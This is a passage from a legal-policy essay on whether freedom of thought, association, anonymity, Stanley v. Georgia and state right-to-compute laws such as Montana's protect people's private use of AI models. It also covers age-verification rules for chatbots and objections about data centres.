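Otto's model has a better claim to the first feature, reliability, than a hosted model, which can disappear quickly, as two Claude models did after the export order in June 2026. But a government could hardly use that example to argue that hosted models are too unreliable to be part of a person's memory, because its own order caused the interruption. Similarly, if officials took away Otto's paper notebook, they could not then argue that it had never been reliable enough to be part of his memory.

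Automatic acceptance is a problem for both men. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies it as the main mistake people make when working with AI. Careful users check what a model tells them, so the model is "consulted, not extended". A criterion of automatic acceptance therefore gives the strongest claim to the users who check least, which is an odd basis for a right.

Clark thinks that generative AI can extend the mind, but *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", which means being as careful about what we let AI do for us as about what we let into our own heads. Such care is hard to reconcile with automatic acceptance, although people also learn to distrust some of their own memories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the concept of an "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019 and which does not require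 automatic acceptance. Without that requirement, a language model qualifies more easily, but a search engine or a well-informed colleague might also qualify.

The fourth feature separates Otto's notes from the model that searches them. He wrote the notes, but he never considered most of what the model learned in training. If a government made him switch models but left his notes alone, he would be roughly in the position of someone who has to buy a different brand of notebook. The switch might still be hard, since people with Alzheimer's disease struggle to learn new routines. The government would take much more if Otto had retrained the model on years of his diaries, because deleting the model would then delete the memories stored in its weights.

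A hosted model also gives its provider considerable power over the user. Carter argues in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* that people who offload thinking to technology expose themselves to new kinds of manipulation that violate freedom of thought. xAI changed Grok's answers by rewriting its system prompt. If the neighbour's model is part of his mind, a provider that changes its answers this way is tampering with his thinking. The neighbour would therefore also give the government a strong reason to regulate his provider if he proved the third step.

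### Whether a limit on the tool is a limit on thought

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. A fist is part of a person, but laws against assault do not violate anyone's right to their own body. An AI model can likewise be part of someone's thinking and still harm other people, for example by sending them threats or breaking into their computers. A government can object to those acts without caring what the user thinks.

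A government's reasons for banning an AI model therefore matter. If it bans a model because the answers might lead users to the wrong political opinions, it is trying to control thought, even if the extended-mind thesis is false. If it bans a model because the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital computers, it is trying to prevent attacks. Users still lose help with their thinking, and a court should count that loss against the ban, especially for someone like Otto, the man in "The Extended Mind" who relies on a notebook as his memory. But the loss does not make the model immune from regulation.

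### Why freedom of thought is absolute

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people manifest their religion or beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but not what they think. Ienca quotes the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, as saying that Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience. States may not suspend the right even in a national emergency. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights also allows limits only on how people manifest their beliefs.

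An absolute right to freedom of thought is tolerable because a thought that stays in someone's head does nothing to anyone else. The state loses little by waiting until the person acts. It would also have to pry into people's minds to enforce a law against thoughts, which would be far worse than the thoughts.

How far human-rights law lets a state restrict the use of AI therefore depends largely on how a court classifies that use. If asking a model a question counts as seeking information, Article 19 applies and the state may impose proportionate restrictions, but if it counts as thought, the state may impose none, however dangerous the model is. The state could not stop someone from running an agent that was attacking a power station if the agent counted as part of that person's mind. No court is likely to accept this, and an absolute right cannot sensibly extend to a tool that acts on other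 people.

Some of the scholars most sympathetic to cognitive liberty also define the absolute right narrowly. Farahany calls freedom of thought absolute but says it covers only "literally what you're thinking or seeing in your mind". She treats mental privacy as a relative right, which a court may balance against society's interests. Blitz thinks an impermeable legal barrier suits the core of freedom of thought but is too simple for its periphery. A UNESCO (2021) report on neurotechnology has a section headed "Freedom of thought is not cognitive liberty".

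A defender of the absolute right could limit it to models that have no internet connection and answer only their owner. Such a model is much closer to private thought. The owner might use its advice to hurt somebody, but people also act on their own ideas, and the police have to wait until they do something. Whether the state should wait here too depends on how much the model adds to what its owner could do alone. Waiting is reasonable if the model only saves its owner an afternoon of library research. But if it supplies a working method for making a biological weapon that the owner could not have devised, the police may not have time to intervene once the owner starts to act.

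### Cognitive liberty as a reason to regulate AI

Supporters of AI regulation also appeal to cognitive liberty. Farahany worries that companies will use AI to manipulate people, particularly those who do not realise they are dealing with AI. She welcomes labels on AI products and the European rules that led TikTok and Meta to let users turn off personalised recommendations. She also wants a strong right to mental privacy, because companies' terms of service typically give them control over the data they collect from users' brains.

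Campaigners for "neurorights", which protect a person's brain and mind, want these rights written into treaties. Ienca describes a 2017 article in *Nature* in which 25 researchers proposed new clauses on both neurotechnology and AI, and says it strongly influenced legislation, most notably in Chile.

Someone can consistently oppose government limits on personal AI while supporting limits on what companies do to their users. The two positions conflict when an adult wants a product that regulators consider manipulative, such as some AI companions. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that telling whether a system extends a person's thinking or makes them dependent requires evidence, which the user is often best placed to provide. *Doom Researching*, however, describes people who let AI decide which questions matter and what to conclude, and who feel that they have accomplished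 something while their own ability to think declines. User testimony would therefore be least reliable in cases of dependence like these, which worry regulators most.

Farahany is too optimistic about conflicts between individuals when she says, "My right to cognitive liberty doesn't trade off with yours." Everyone can have a right to keep their brain data private at the same time, but a right to run any AI model does involve trade-offs between people, because one person's model can attack another person's computer.

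Lawrence, who supports cognitive liberty, wants its advocates to say when the state may override it. He lists five interests that courts already recognise and might apply: the well-being of children, public health, the prevention of addiction, the privacy of the home and public safety. He expects judges to refuse to recognise the right if it has no such limits. If the right covered MDMA in psychotherapy, for example, they would ask whether it also covered every other drug for every other purpose.

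He also fears "cognitive Lochnerism". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. For decades afterwards, employers used such arguments against laws that protected workers. AI companies could similarly invoke their users' freedom of thought to defeat laws that protect those users.

Mental privacy does favour models that people run themselves. The provider of a hosted model receives everything its users type, including worries they would not tell their families, whereas someone who runs a model at home can think with it unobserved. A law that allowed only hosted models would move these private thoughts onto companies' servers, where the companies, and sometimes the police, could read them. An advocate of mental privacy could therefore support strict rules for providers and still oppose a ban on home-run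 models.

### *Stanley v. Georgia*

The nearest American precedent for using AI in private is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police searching Robert Stanley's home found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, although the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Georgia claimed the right to protect Stanley's mind from the effects of obscenity. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the government "has no business" telling someone alone at home what to read or watch.

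Advocates of cognitive liberty often quote Marshall's remark in *Stanley* that the American constitutional tradition rebels at giving government "the power to control men's minds". The decision could help them even if courts hold that model weights are not speech, because the Court explained in 1971 that the right to keep obscene material at home does not depend on whether the Constitution protects obscenity. An owner whose weights fail Krause's test for code might therefore still cite *Stanley*. But a court could decide that the precedent does not apply, because Stanley's films conveyed something to anyone who watched them, whereas an owner has to run a model to get anything from it.

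### *United States v. Anderegg*

A recent prosecution, *United States v. Anderegg*, tested *Stanley* on images made with AI. According to Lee (2026), the government alleged that Steven Anderegg had installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and used it to make obscene images of minors. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing such images, and with transferring them to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no real child. In 2025 James Peterson, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* and let the others proceed. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld his decision.

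Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion. The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet and his computer had travelled in interstate commerce. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also wanted to limit *Stanley* to obscene material about adults, but the judges held that the 1969 decision depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

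The harder question was whether the case fell instead under *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), in which the Supreme Court let states punish people for possessing sexual images of real children, even at home. The Court distinguished *Stanley* because Ohio was protecting the victims, not trying to regulate the owner's mind. No real child appeared in Anderegg's images, so the government needed other reasons. It argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might encourage abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for images of real children, and that AI had made the two kinds hard to tell apart. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), and the Seventh Circuit considered itself bound, despite "some misgivings".

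Two of the three judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court because image generators have improved so much since 2002. They noted that researchers had found illegal images of real children in a major training dataset. If demand for AI images creates demand for such training material, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all. Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

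*Anderegg* offers limited support to owners of AI models. The court protected the possession of certain images at home, and nobody had charged Anderegg with possessing Stable Diffusion. The trial court also let the charge of producing the images stand, and the Seventh Circuit did not review that charge. This matters because running a model always produces something. People who generate lawful text or pictures can rely on ordinary free-speech arguments, but *Anderegg* does not establish a separate right to generate whatever one likes in private.

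### The limits of *Stanley*

In several cases in the early 1970s, the Supreme Court refused to extend *Stanley* beyond the home. People may keep obscene material there, but they have no right to buy it, import it for their own use or carry it across state lines. If courts treated AI models the same way, a ban on publishing or importing a model's weights would not violate *Stanley*. People who already had a copy could keep it, while everyone else would have a right to possess one but no lawful way to get it.

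Users of hosted models would gain almost nothing from *Stanley*, because they do not possess the model. People who run an open-weight model on a rented machine are slightly better placed because they control their copy, but the copy is still in someone else's building. The case fits only those who can afford a computer powerful enough to run the model at home.

Marshall also wrote a footnote in *Stanley* that left governments free to criminalise the possession of drugs, firearms and stolen goods. The footnote complicates Boire's use of the opinion to attack drug laws. It is also a problem for owners of AI models, because a government will compare a dangerous model to a firearm, while its owner will compare it to a shelf of books. Both comparisons are partly right for a model that can explain a poem and write malware.

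The same footnote allowed that compelling reasons might override the right in other cases, and the Court later found such reasons in *Osborne*. The government would still need good evidence. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court would not let it ban images merely because they might encourage someone to commit a crime at some indefinite time. A model that can carry out a cyberattack is more directly connected to the crime than a picture that might encourage one, so this reasoning would protect the model's owner less.

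Suppose Congress made it a crime to possess a particular open-weight model, and police found a copy on the laptop of a retired teacher who used it only to sort through old family letters. If Congress had banned the model because it repeated a foreign government's propaganda, it would have been trying to protect her mind, as Georgia tried to protect Stanley's, and she would have a strong defence. If Congress had banned it because anyone with a copy could shut down a hospital's network, the court would be more likely to follow *Osborne*, even though her own use was harmless.

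## Freedom of association, anonymity and identity checks

The retired teacher with her family letters uses her model alone, but other people build models in groups, and some treat an AI companion as a friend or partner. A growing number of laws also require people to prove their age before using an app or a chatbot. People who object to limits on these activities can appeal to freedom of association and to a right to remain anonymous that American courts developed alongside it.

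### Expressive and intimate association

The Supreme Court inferred freedom of association, which the First Amendment does not mention, from rights that people exercise in groups. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), it distinguished two forms of this freedom. The Jaycees, a club for young businessmen, did not admit women as full members. When two Minnesota chapters admitted them anyway, the national organisation threatened to expel the chapters, and the state's human rights department sided with the chapters. The Court ruled 7–0 against the Jaycees. Teaching American History's *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* calls this the first case in which the Court tried to balance a group's right of association with a state's interest in preventing discrimination.

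The right of intimate association protects "certain intimate human relationships", as Justice William Brennan put it in the Jaycees case. A family is the clearest example, and a large company is at the other extreme. Brennan considered how small a group is, how carefully it chooses its members and how far it excludes outsiders. The Jaycees chapters did not qualify because they had hundreds of members and accepted almost any young man who applied.

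The right of expressive association protects people who join together to speak, assemble, petition the government or practise a religion. A state may restrict it only to serve a compelling interest that is unrelated to suppressing ideas and that significantly less restrictive means could not achieve. As worded, this test is stricter than the *O'Brien* test. Brennan held that ending discrimination against women satisfied the stricter test, partly because the Jaycees could still promote whatever views they liked. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but wanted to give much less protection to groups whose main purpose is not expression. She included the Jaycees among these groups because they were primarily a business network, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* explains.

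### The right to remain anonymous

In the 1950s Alabama tried to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from operating in the state, and a court ordered the NAACP to hand over its records. It produced everything except its membership list (Teaching American History, *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. State of Alabama*). In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state could not have the list. The NAACP had evidence that members whose names came out had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence (Free Speech Center), and the Court concluded that disclosure would probably drive people away from the group.

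The Court later protected an individual's right to speak anonymously. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law that banned anonymous campaign literature, including truthful leaflets by people acting on their own. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

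This right has limits. In 2010, the Court let Washington State release the names of people who sign referendum petitions, unless a particular group of signers could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals.

### Groups that build open models across borders

A hundred volunteers in a dozen countries might train a translation model for a language that big companies neglect, exchanging code, texts and successive versions of the weights, and then publish the final model. Their collaboration is a form of association. If the American members needed a licence to send weights to their foreign colleagues, the group might have to split in two, even if no government objected to the finished model. The deemed export rule, or any limit on access by nationality, could also separate colleagues in the same laboratory.

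The volunteers can plausibly claim to be an expressive association, particularly if they publish papers or campaign for open AI. The Court has said since *Roberts* that a group can qualify even if spreading a message is not its purpose. A consortium of companies that builds a shared product looks more like O'Connor's business network.

A government would have two good replies. First, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so only members with such rights could sue. Second, when plaintiffs raised freedom of association in the 2010 case on material support for terrorist organisations, the Court answered that the law let them join the groups and only stopped them from giving support. An export rule would similarly let the volunteers meet, talk and criticise the rule while forbidding them to send each other a file.

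A ban on sharing model weights would leave a group formed to build a model with little to do together. But the main dispute over such a ban is whether sending the weights is speech, and freedom of association does little to settle that. It would matter more if a law forbade Americans to join any AI project with Chinese members, because that law would restrict the group even if nobody exchanged weights. No court appears to have applied the association cases to a group that builds AI models, so both sides would have to argue from cases about clubs, charities and political organisations.

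### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot with a continuing role in the user's life, such as friend, partner or confidant. *AI Companions and Family Law* argues that people are "in a relationship" with a companion in a way they are not with a self-driving car or a coding tool. If so, a user might invoke a right of intimate association against a law that altered the companion's personality or took it away.

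Very few lawyers, if any, seem to have developed this claim, and *Roberts* is a poor basis for it. Brennan wrote about human relationships, and nobody has shown that an AI system is a person one can associate with in the legal sense. The user could answer that the right belongs to the human, so the companion needs no rights. Even so, the features Brennan looked for are mostly missing. A commercial companion accepts anyone who opens an account, so only the user chooses the relationship. The relationship is not secluded either, because a company runs the companion and can read the conversations.

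A widower who has talked to the same AI companion every evening for three years may still suffer badly when it disappears. Legislators should take that into account, but his objection does not require a right of association. He can say that he has lost conversations he wanted to have, which is the same claim to receive information that other chatbot users make. Companion users also form associations in the ordinary sense when they meet each other in online forums, but limits on the product do not restrict those forums.

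Critics of companion laws have mostly relied on free speech as well. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects to a New York bill that would let the government punish chatbot statements it considered false or harmful. The bill would also shut some companions down for 24 hours whenever a user seemed to express thoughts of self-harm. That could cut someone off at a very bad moment, which is a good argument against the bill whether or not the law recognises a relationship between the user and the companion.

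### Chatbot and app-store age rules in 2026

Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed chatbot laws in 15 states by August. A later count in the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker of the same name (2026) found nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Many of them do not concern age, and some only require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human.

A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October bars twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), a company that breaks the law could have to pay damages, shut down its chatbot and destroy data.

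The law also affects adults. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cites the bill's text, which bars companies from offering these features to anyone whose age they have not checked. The bill's definition covers any generative system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, so it probably includes general assistants as well as companions. An adult who refuses the check can apparently use only the children's version of the chatbot.

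To limit the loss of privacy, New York requires companies to offer several ways to check age, including at least one that does not rely on a government identity document, and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

Nobody appears to have challenged a chatbot age rule in court by early December 2026. The closest case concerns a Texas law that makes app stores check the age of every account holder and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Robert Pitman, a federal trial judge, blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, put his order on hold in June 2026, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene on 6 July (Chung, 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Block Texas App Store Age Verification Law*). The refusal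 let the law take effect but did not decide whether it is constitutional. The trade association that brought the Texas case, whose members include Apple and Google, has also sued over a similar law in Utah.

Courts disagree about age limits for social media. In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio, a decision that Masnick (2026) blames on a "moral panic" about what social media does to children. In November NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York and Vermont over two more laws about children online. It argues that Vermont's law would push websites to collect sensitive information from all users, including adults (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

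### How far *Paxton* reaches

States defending these laws rely on *Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks on pornographic websites. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that the power to set an age limit includes the power to ask for proof of age, as with alcohol and fireworks. Adults have a right to see much of this material, but Thomas wrote that they have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

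That reasoning applies much better to lewd conversations with a chatbot than to help with homework, because minors have a right to read about the French Revolution but not to see obscene material. Thomas accepted in a footnote that burdens on fully protected speech trigger the same level of scrutiny as bans. EFF condemned the decision but also stresses that it applies only to certain sexual material.

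The narrow reading of *Paxton* is the better one, but it may not prevent age checks for chatbot users. A state could argue that a check for every chatbot is content-neutral because it applies whatever people talk about, so intermediate scrutiny would apply even if *Paxton* did not. New York would find this harder to argue because encouraging self-harm is plainly a matter of content, although a ban on pretending to be human looks more like a rule about deception. The Fifth Circuit's order also suggests that some judges will give great weight to a state's interest in protecting children, even when the law covers almost every app on a phone.

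Human-rights law would place more weight on how age is checked. Under *Paxton*, Texas could require identity documents or financial records even if face scans were less intrusive. The UN Human Rights Committee's least-intrusive-means test would require a government that demanded passports to explain why an age estimate was not enough. New York's law requires an alternative to official documents, which would help the state defend it under that test.

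Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification altogether and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls protect only children whose parents use them, which is one reason legislators keep proposing age checks.

### The chilling effect of giving one's name

The best argument here is that identity checks can deter adults from asking lawful questions. Someone who wants to know how to leave a violent husband, or whether a symptom might be HIV, may not ask if they must first upload a driving licence. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. People could still read the material, but many would not want the government to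 know they had asked for it.

Justice Elena Kagan made a similar argument in her *Paxton* dissent, writing that an online age check is unlike showing ID at the door of a club because the website might sell the information, lose it to hackers or have to give it to a court. Thomas replied that websites and verification companies have every incentive to protect their users' privacy, and that stigma had never exempted pornography from regulation. His first point is optimistic, given how often companies lose data. A chatbot may also hold far more revealing information than a list of films someone has watched.

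It is uncertain how much identity checks deter users. People who pay for a hosted model have usually already given the company their name and card number, yet they still ask it intimate questions. A challenger would need evidence of how many users give up when they reach an age check, comparable to the NAACP's evidence that members had lost their jobs after being identified.

Age checks can also affect people who would not mind them. The trial court in *Paxton* found that the checks cost at least $40,000 for every 100,000 users, which is trivial for OpenAI but not for a volunteer who hosts a model for free. After the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media in 2025, Bluesky and Nextdoor announced that they would block the whole state, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). People who run an open-weight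 model at home avoid these checks, unless the government also requires one before they download the model.

Most of this argument is about expression. A person who uses a chatbot alone has not joined anything, so *Lamont* supports their claim better than the NAACP case does. Freedom of association strengthens the argument when the users are a group. For example, eighty warehouse workers who want to form a union might share a hosted model to write leaflets and plan meetings. If a law made the provider verify each worker's identity and keep the records, anyone who obtained those records would have something close to the membership list that Alabama demanded from the NAACP.

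The workers could cite *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had made charities report their major donors to the attorney general, who promised to keep the names secret but let some leak. The Supreme Court required the rule to be narrowly tailored, a stricter test than the one it applied in *Paxton*, and held that disclosure can deter people even if the public never sees the names. It struck down the rule because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them to investigate fraud. A law that identified every user of a model to catch a few criminals might fail for the same reason.

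This claim would survive even if courts decided that a chatbot's output is not speech, because the workers would be protecting their membership, not the leaflets the model drafted. They would have a much weaker case against a law like New York's, which requires companies to delete age data after checking it.

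## State laws that declare a right to compute

Someone who runs a model alone at home has trouble showing that this counts as speech, thought or association. In 2025 Montana tried to remove this difficulty by passing a law that directly protects the private use of computers, which its supporters call a "right to compute". Montana was the first state to pass such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

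### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) builds on the state constitution's right to acquire, possess and protect property and its right to freedom of expression. The legislature found that these include "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". The act therefore applies strict scrutiny to any government action that restricts the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes, requiring the restriction to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

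The broad definition of computational resources covers any tool, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that helps people process, store or use information. This includes laptops, model weights and data centres and, if the definition is read literally, slide rules.

A compelling interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

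1. Making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI has a risk management policy.
2. Dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public.
3. Protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content.
4. Preventing or stopping common-law nuisances caused by data centres, such as unreasonable noise.

The list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept other interests.

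The Act's main clause is badly drafted. It refers to restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and this phrase could describe all such restrictions or only some of them. If it describes only some, a challenger must first prove that a restriction violates those rights, so the Act adds very little. The findings set out the same test without the phrase, which favours the broader reading.

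The Act also requires a reasonable risk management policy from anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This duty is light, because the operator may write the policy after the system is running, a plan prepared under federal rules is enough, and the Act itself sets no penalty. A system is critical only if it makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define.

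A stricter earlier version of the bill required shutdowns, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with the policy. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) still displays the old title, which refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) describes a duty to let human operators take over in an emergency, which is not in the enacted text.

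Nothing in the Act may be read to preempt, or override, federal law. A state could not do that anyway, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme.

The Montana Senate passed the bill 50–0 on 1 March 2025, and the House passed it 61–38 on 28 March (Olness and Dietrich 2025, *2025 Capitol Tracker*). Only three House Democrats supported it in the final vote, although all eight on the House committee had done so a week earlier. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April.

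### Zolnikov, Thierer and the model bill

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator who calls himself "liberty-minded", sponsored the bill. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market Montana think tank on whose board he serves, and built on a 2023 state law protecting cryptocurrency mining (Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*). Zolnikov said there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that Montana had gone the opposite way.

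Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, says he has argued for a right to compute "in a broad sense" for 34 years, though he did not help write the original bill (R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*). He says such a right reverses the burden of proof, so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty" (R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*). The comparison with criminal trials is loose, because a trial deals with a past event, while a rule about a dangerous model is meant to prevent a future one.

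The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, adopted its own *Right to Compute Act* in August 2025, four months after Montana's became law. ALEC's version repeats Montana's test and its four examples almost word for word but drops the duty on infrastructure operators. Its findings name only property as the source of the right, although the main clause still mentions free expression.

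### The argument from property

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute defends these laws in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley says that computers amplify human thinking, as the abacus and the slide rule did, and that the freedom to use one is an extension of rights people already have. Barkley argues that the government should punish people who use computers to commit fraud or harassment and leave alone those who merely own powerful ones.

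The main example in Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained* is a family told that their home server or local AI system is too powerful to run without special approval. Barkley and Chinault say that California's vetoed SB 1047 moved in this direction by setting computing-power thresholds. They concede that those thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers, but fear that later laws would lower them.

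For people who run their own models, property has an advantage over free speech as a basis for a right to compute. If the state forbids an owner to run a program on a computer she bought, she loses some of the use of her property, whether or not she has an audience or anyone can read the model's weights.

Owners have never been free to use their property however they like. A state can limit how much explosive fertiliser a farmer stores in his own barn. Courts usually apply only rational-basis review to economic regulations of this kind, and they may uphold one for a reason the legislature never considered. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* gives this leniency as the main reason for passing right-to-compute laws, since they would make the government produce evidence to justify its restrictions.

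The property argument is also weaker for people who use hosted models, because they own neither the model nor the servers. The Act protects "use" as well as ownership, and its definition of government action mentions an owner's "invitees", a property-law term for guests and customers. A subscriber might count as an invitee of the company that owns the servers, but that stretches the term when the subscriber is typing a question at home.

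### Bills in other states

New Hampshire has come closest to following Montana. In January 2025 Keith Ammon, a Republican representative, proposed a constitutional amendment, CACR 6, which the state House killed. Ammon tried again in 2026 with an ordinary bill, HB 1124, which bases the right on privacy as well as property and expression. At one hearing Ammon had an AI tool testify aloud.

The bill passed its House committee 15–0 on 3 March and the full House by voice vote on 11 March, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). On 14 May the Senate followed its committee's 5–0 recommendation and sent the bill to "interim study" instead of passing it. Montana's therefore still appears to be the only state law declaring a right to compute.

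In Ohio, Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced HB 392 in July 2025. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026 (FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*), but the full House had not passed it by August (Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*). The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require state agencies and local governments to meet the compelling-interest test. Its definition of "state agency" expressly excludes the General Assembly, so the legislature could still restrict computing.

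Legislators also introduced versions in South Carolina (H 4657) and Virginia (HB 1521). In late April 2026, Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* listed neither bill as actively moving or failed. A similar measure in Idaho did not get out of committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

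### Whether the laws mainly protect data centres

The most common objection is that these laws will help companies that build data centres more than people with laptops. In *Interested Party Testimony* for an Ohio environmental group, Rutschilling (2026) argues that HB 392 "trades away local control" to some of the largest new water users the state has seen. Rutschilling says that a very large data centre uses one to five million gallons a day, yet the bill's list of compelling interests "pointedly does not name protecting a local water supply".

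The Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse* (2026) adds that cities would have to defend "routine zoning conditions" under a standard meant for exceptional cases. Even a city that expected to win a lawsuit might avoid setting conditions because of the cost.

Supporters reply that the laws leave room for such rules. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying affiliate, denies in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the right is a "carveout" for AI companies and points to the exception for nuisances caused by data centres. A court could also decide that drinking water is a compelling interest even though the laws do not list it.

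Papers from other supporters weaken this reply. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) objected to the nuisance exception because hostile towns might use it to extract money from data centres after they are built. The Buckeye Institute's *Striking a Balance* (2026) lists local data-centre regulations, along with limits on tobacco sales and holiday rentals, among the policies Ohio's legislature should consider overriding.

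The objection is strongest in Ohio. Towns seldom try to control what residents run on their laptops, but they regularly decide where large buildings may go and how much water they may draw. A law that binds towns but not the legislature will therefore mostly affect data centres. Legislators who want to protect individuals could apply the right only to devices that people keep for their own use, and leave zoning powers unchanged.

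### Whether the laws add anything

Zolnikov has summarised Montana's law as "Everything is legal except for what's not". In the forum thread *Right to compute laws may be coming to your state this year*, a commenter mocked this as a guarantee that all AI use is legal except the uses the law forbids. A more serious version of the complaint is that a statute is unnecessary because constitutions already protect speech and property.

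Barkley and Chinault answer that lawmakers often need to state an implied right clearly once a new technology becomes a target for regulation. Appleseed AI goes further and predicts that courts in the other 49 states will uphold AI laws on any conceivable rational ground. This is too pessimistic, because the First Amendment would already require strict scrutiny of a state law that forbade chatbots to discuss abortion, and courts in the encryption cases applied intermediate scrutiny even to rules about what code does.

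The Montana Act could make a large difference where free-speech claims are weak. Its definition of computational resources covers object code and model weights, whether or not they communicate anything. The Act also protects someone who runs a model in private and never publishes the output. A federal court might treat a limit on the computing power of home machines as ordinary economic regulation, but in Montana the limit would need a compelling reason.

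### Whether writing the right down invites regulation

Some supporters of open computing worry that a law listing acceptable reasons to restrict it will encourage restrictions. For example, the Ohio bill names protection from harmful AI-generated content as a compelling interest but does not specify whose conduct the government may target. Reason Foundation warned in its testimony that this "opens the door" to punishing the company that made a model instead of the person who misused it. Montana's version is narrower because it refers to people who distribute such content knowing what it is.

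Alexander Hamilton made a similar objection to a federal bill of rights in 1788. He argued that the federal government had no power over the press, and that a clause protecting the press might suggest that it did. This argument has less force against a state law like Montana's, because states can already legislate on almost anything that a constitution does not forbid, including computers.

Barkley replies that the right to compute "doesn't create a new right; it affirms an existing one", and that the listed interests show governments can still deal with real harms. The list does make some restrictions easier to defend under the Act, because a state lawyer can cite it instead of arguing that fraud or deepfakes are serious enough to justify a restriction. But it cannot weaken the First Amendment, so a deepfake law that restricts protected speech would still have to pass the federal test.

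### A ban on running one model at home

Suppose a Montana state agency forbids residents to run Larch, an open-weight model, at home. Tests have shown that Larch can find and exploit flaws in hospital networks. A beekeeper in Billings uses it on her own computer to keep records of her hives, and she challenges the rule under the Act. A court would have to consider each part of the test:

1. **Government entity.** The agency is part of the state government, so the Act applies.
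2. **Government action.** This includes a rule restricting the "common or intended use" of a resource by its owner, and people download Larch in order to run it.
3. **Computational resource.** The definition names both software and hardware, so it covers the model and her computer.
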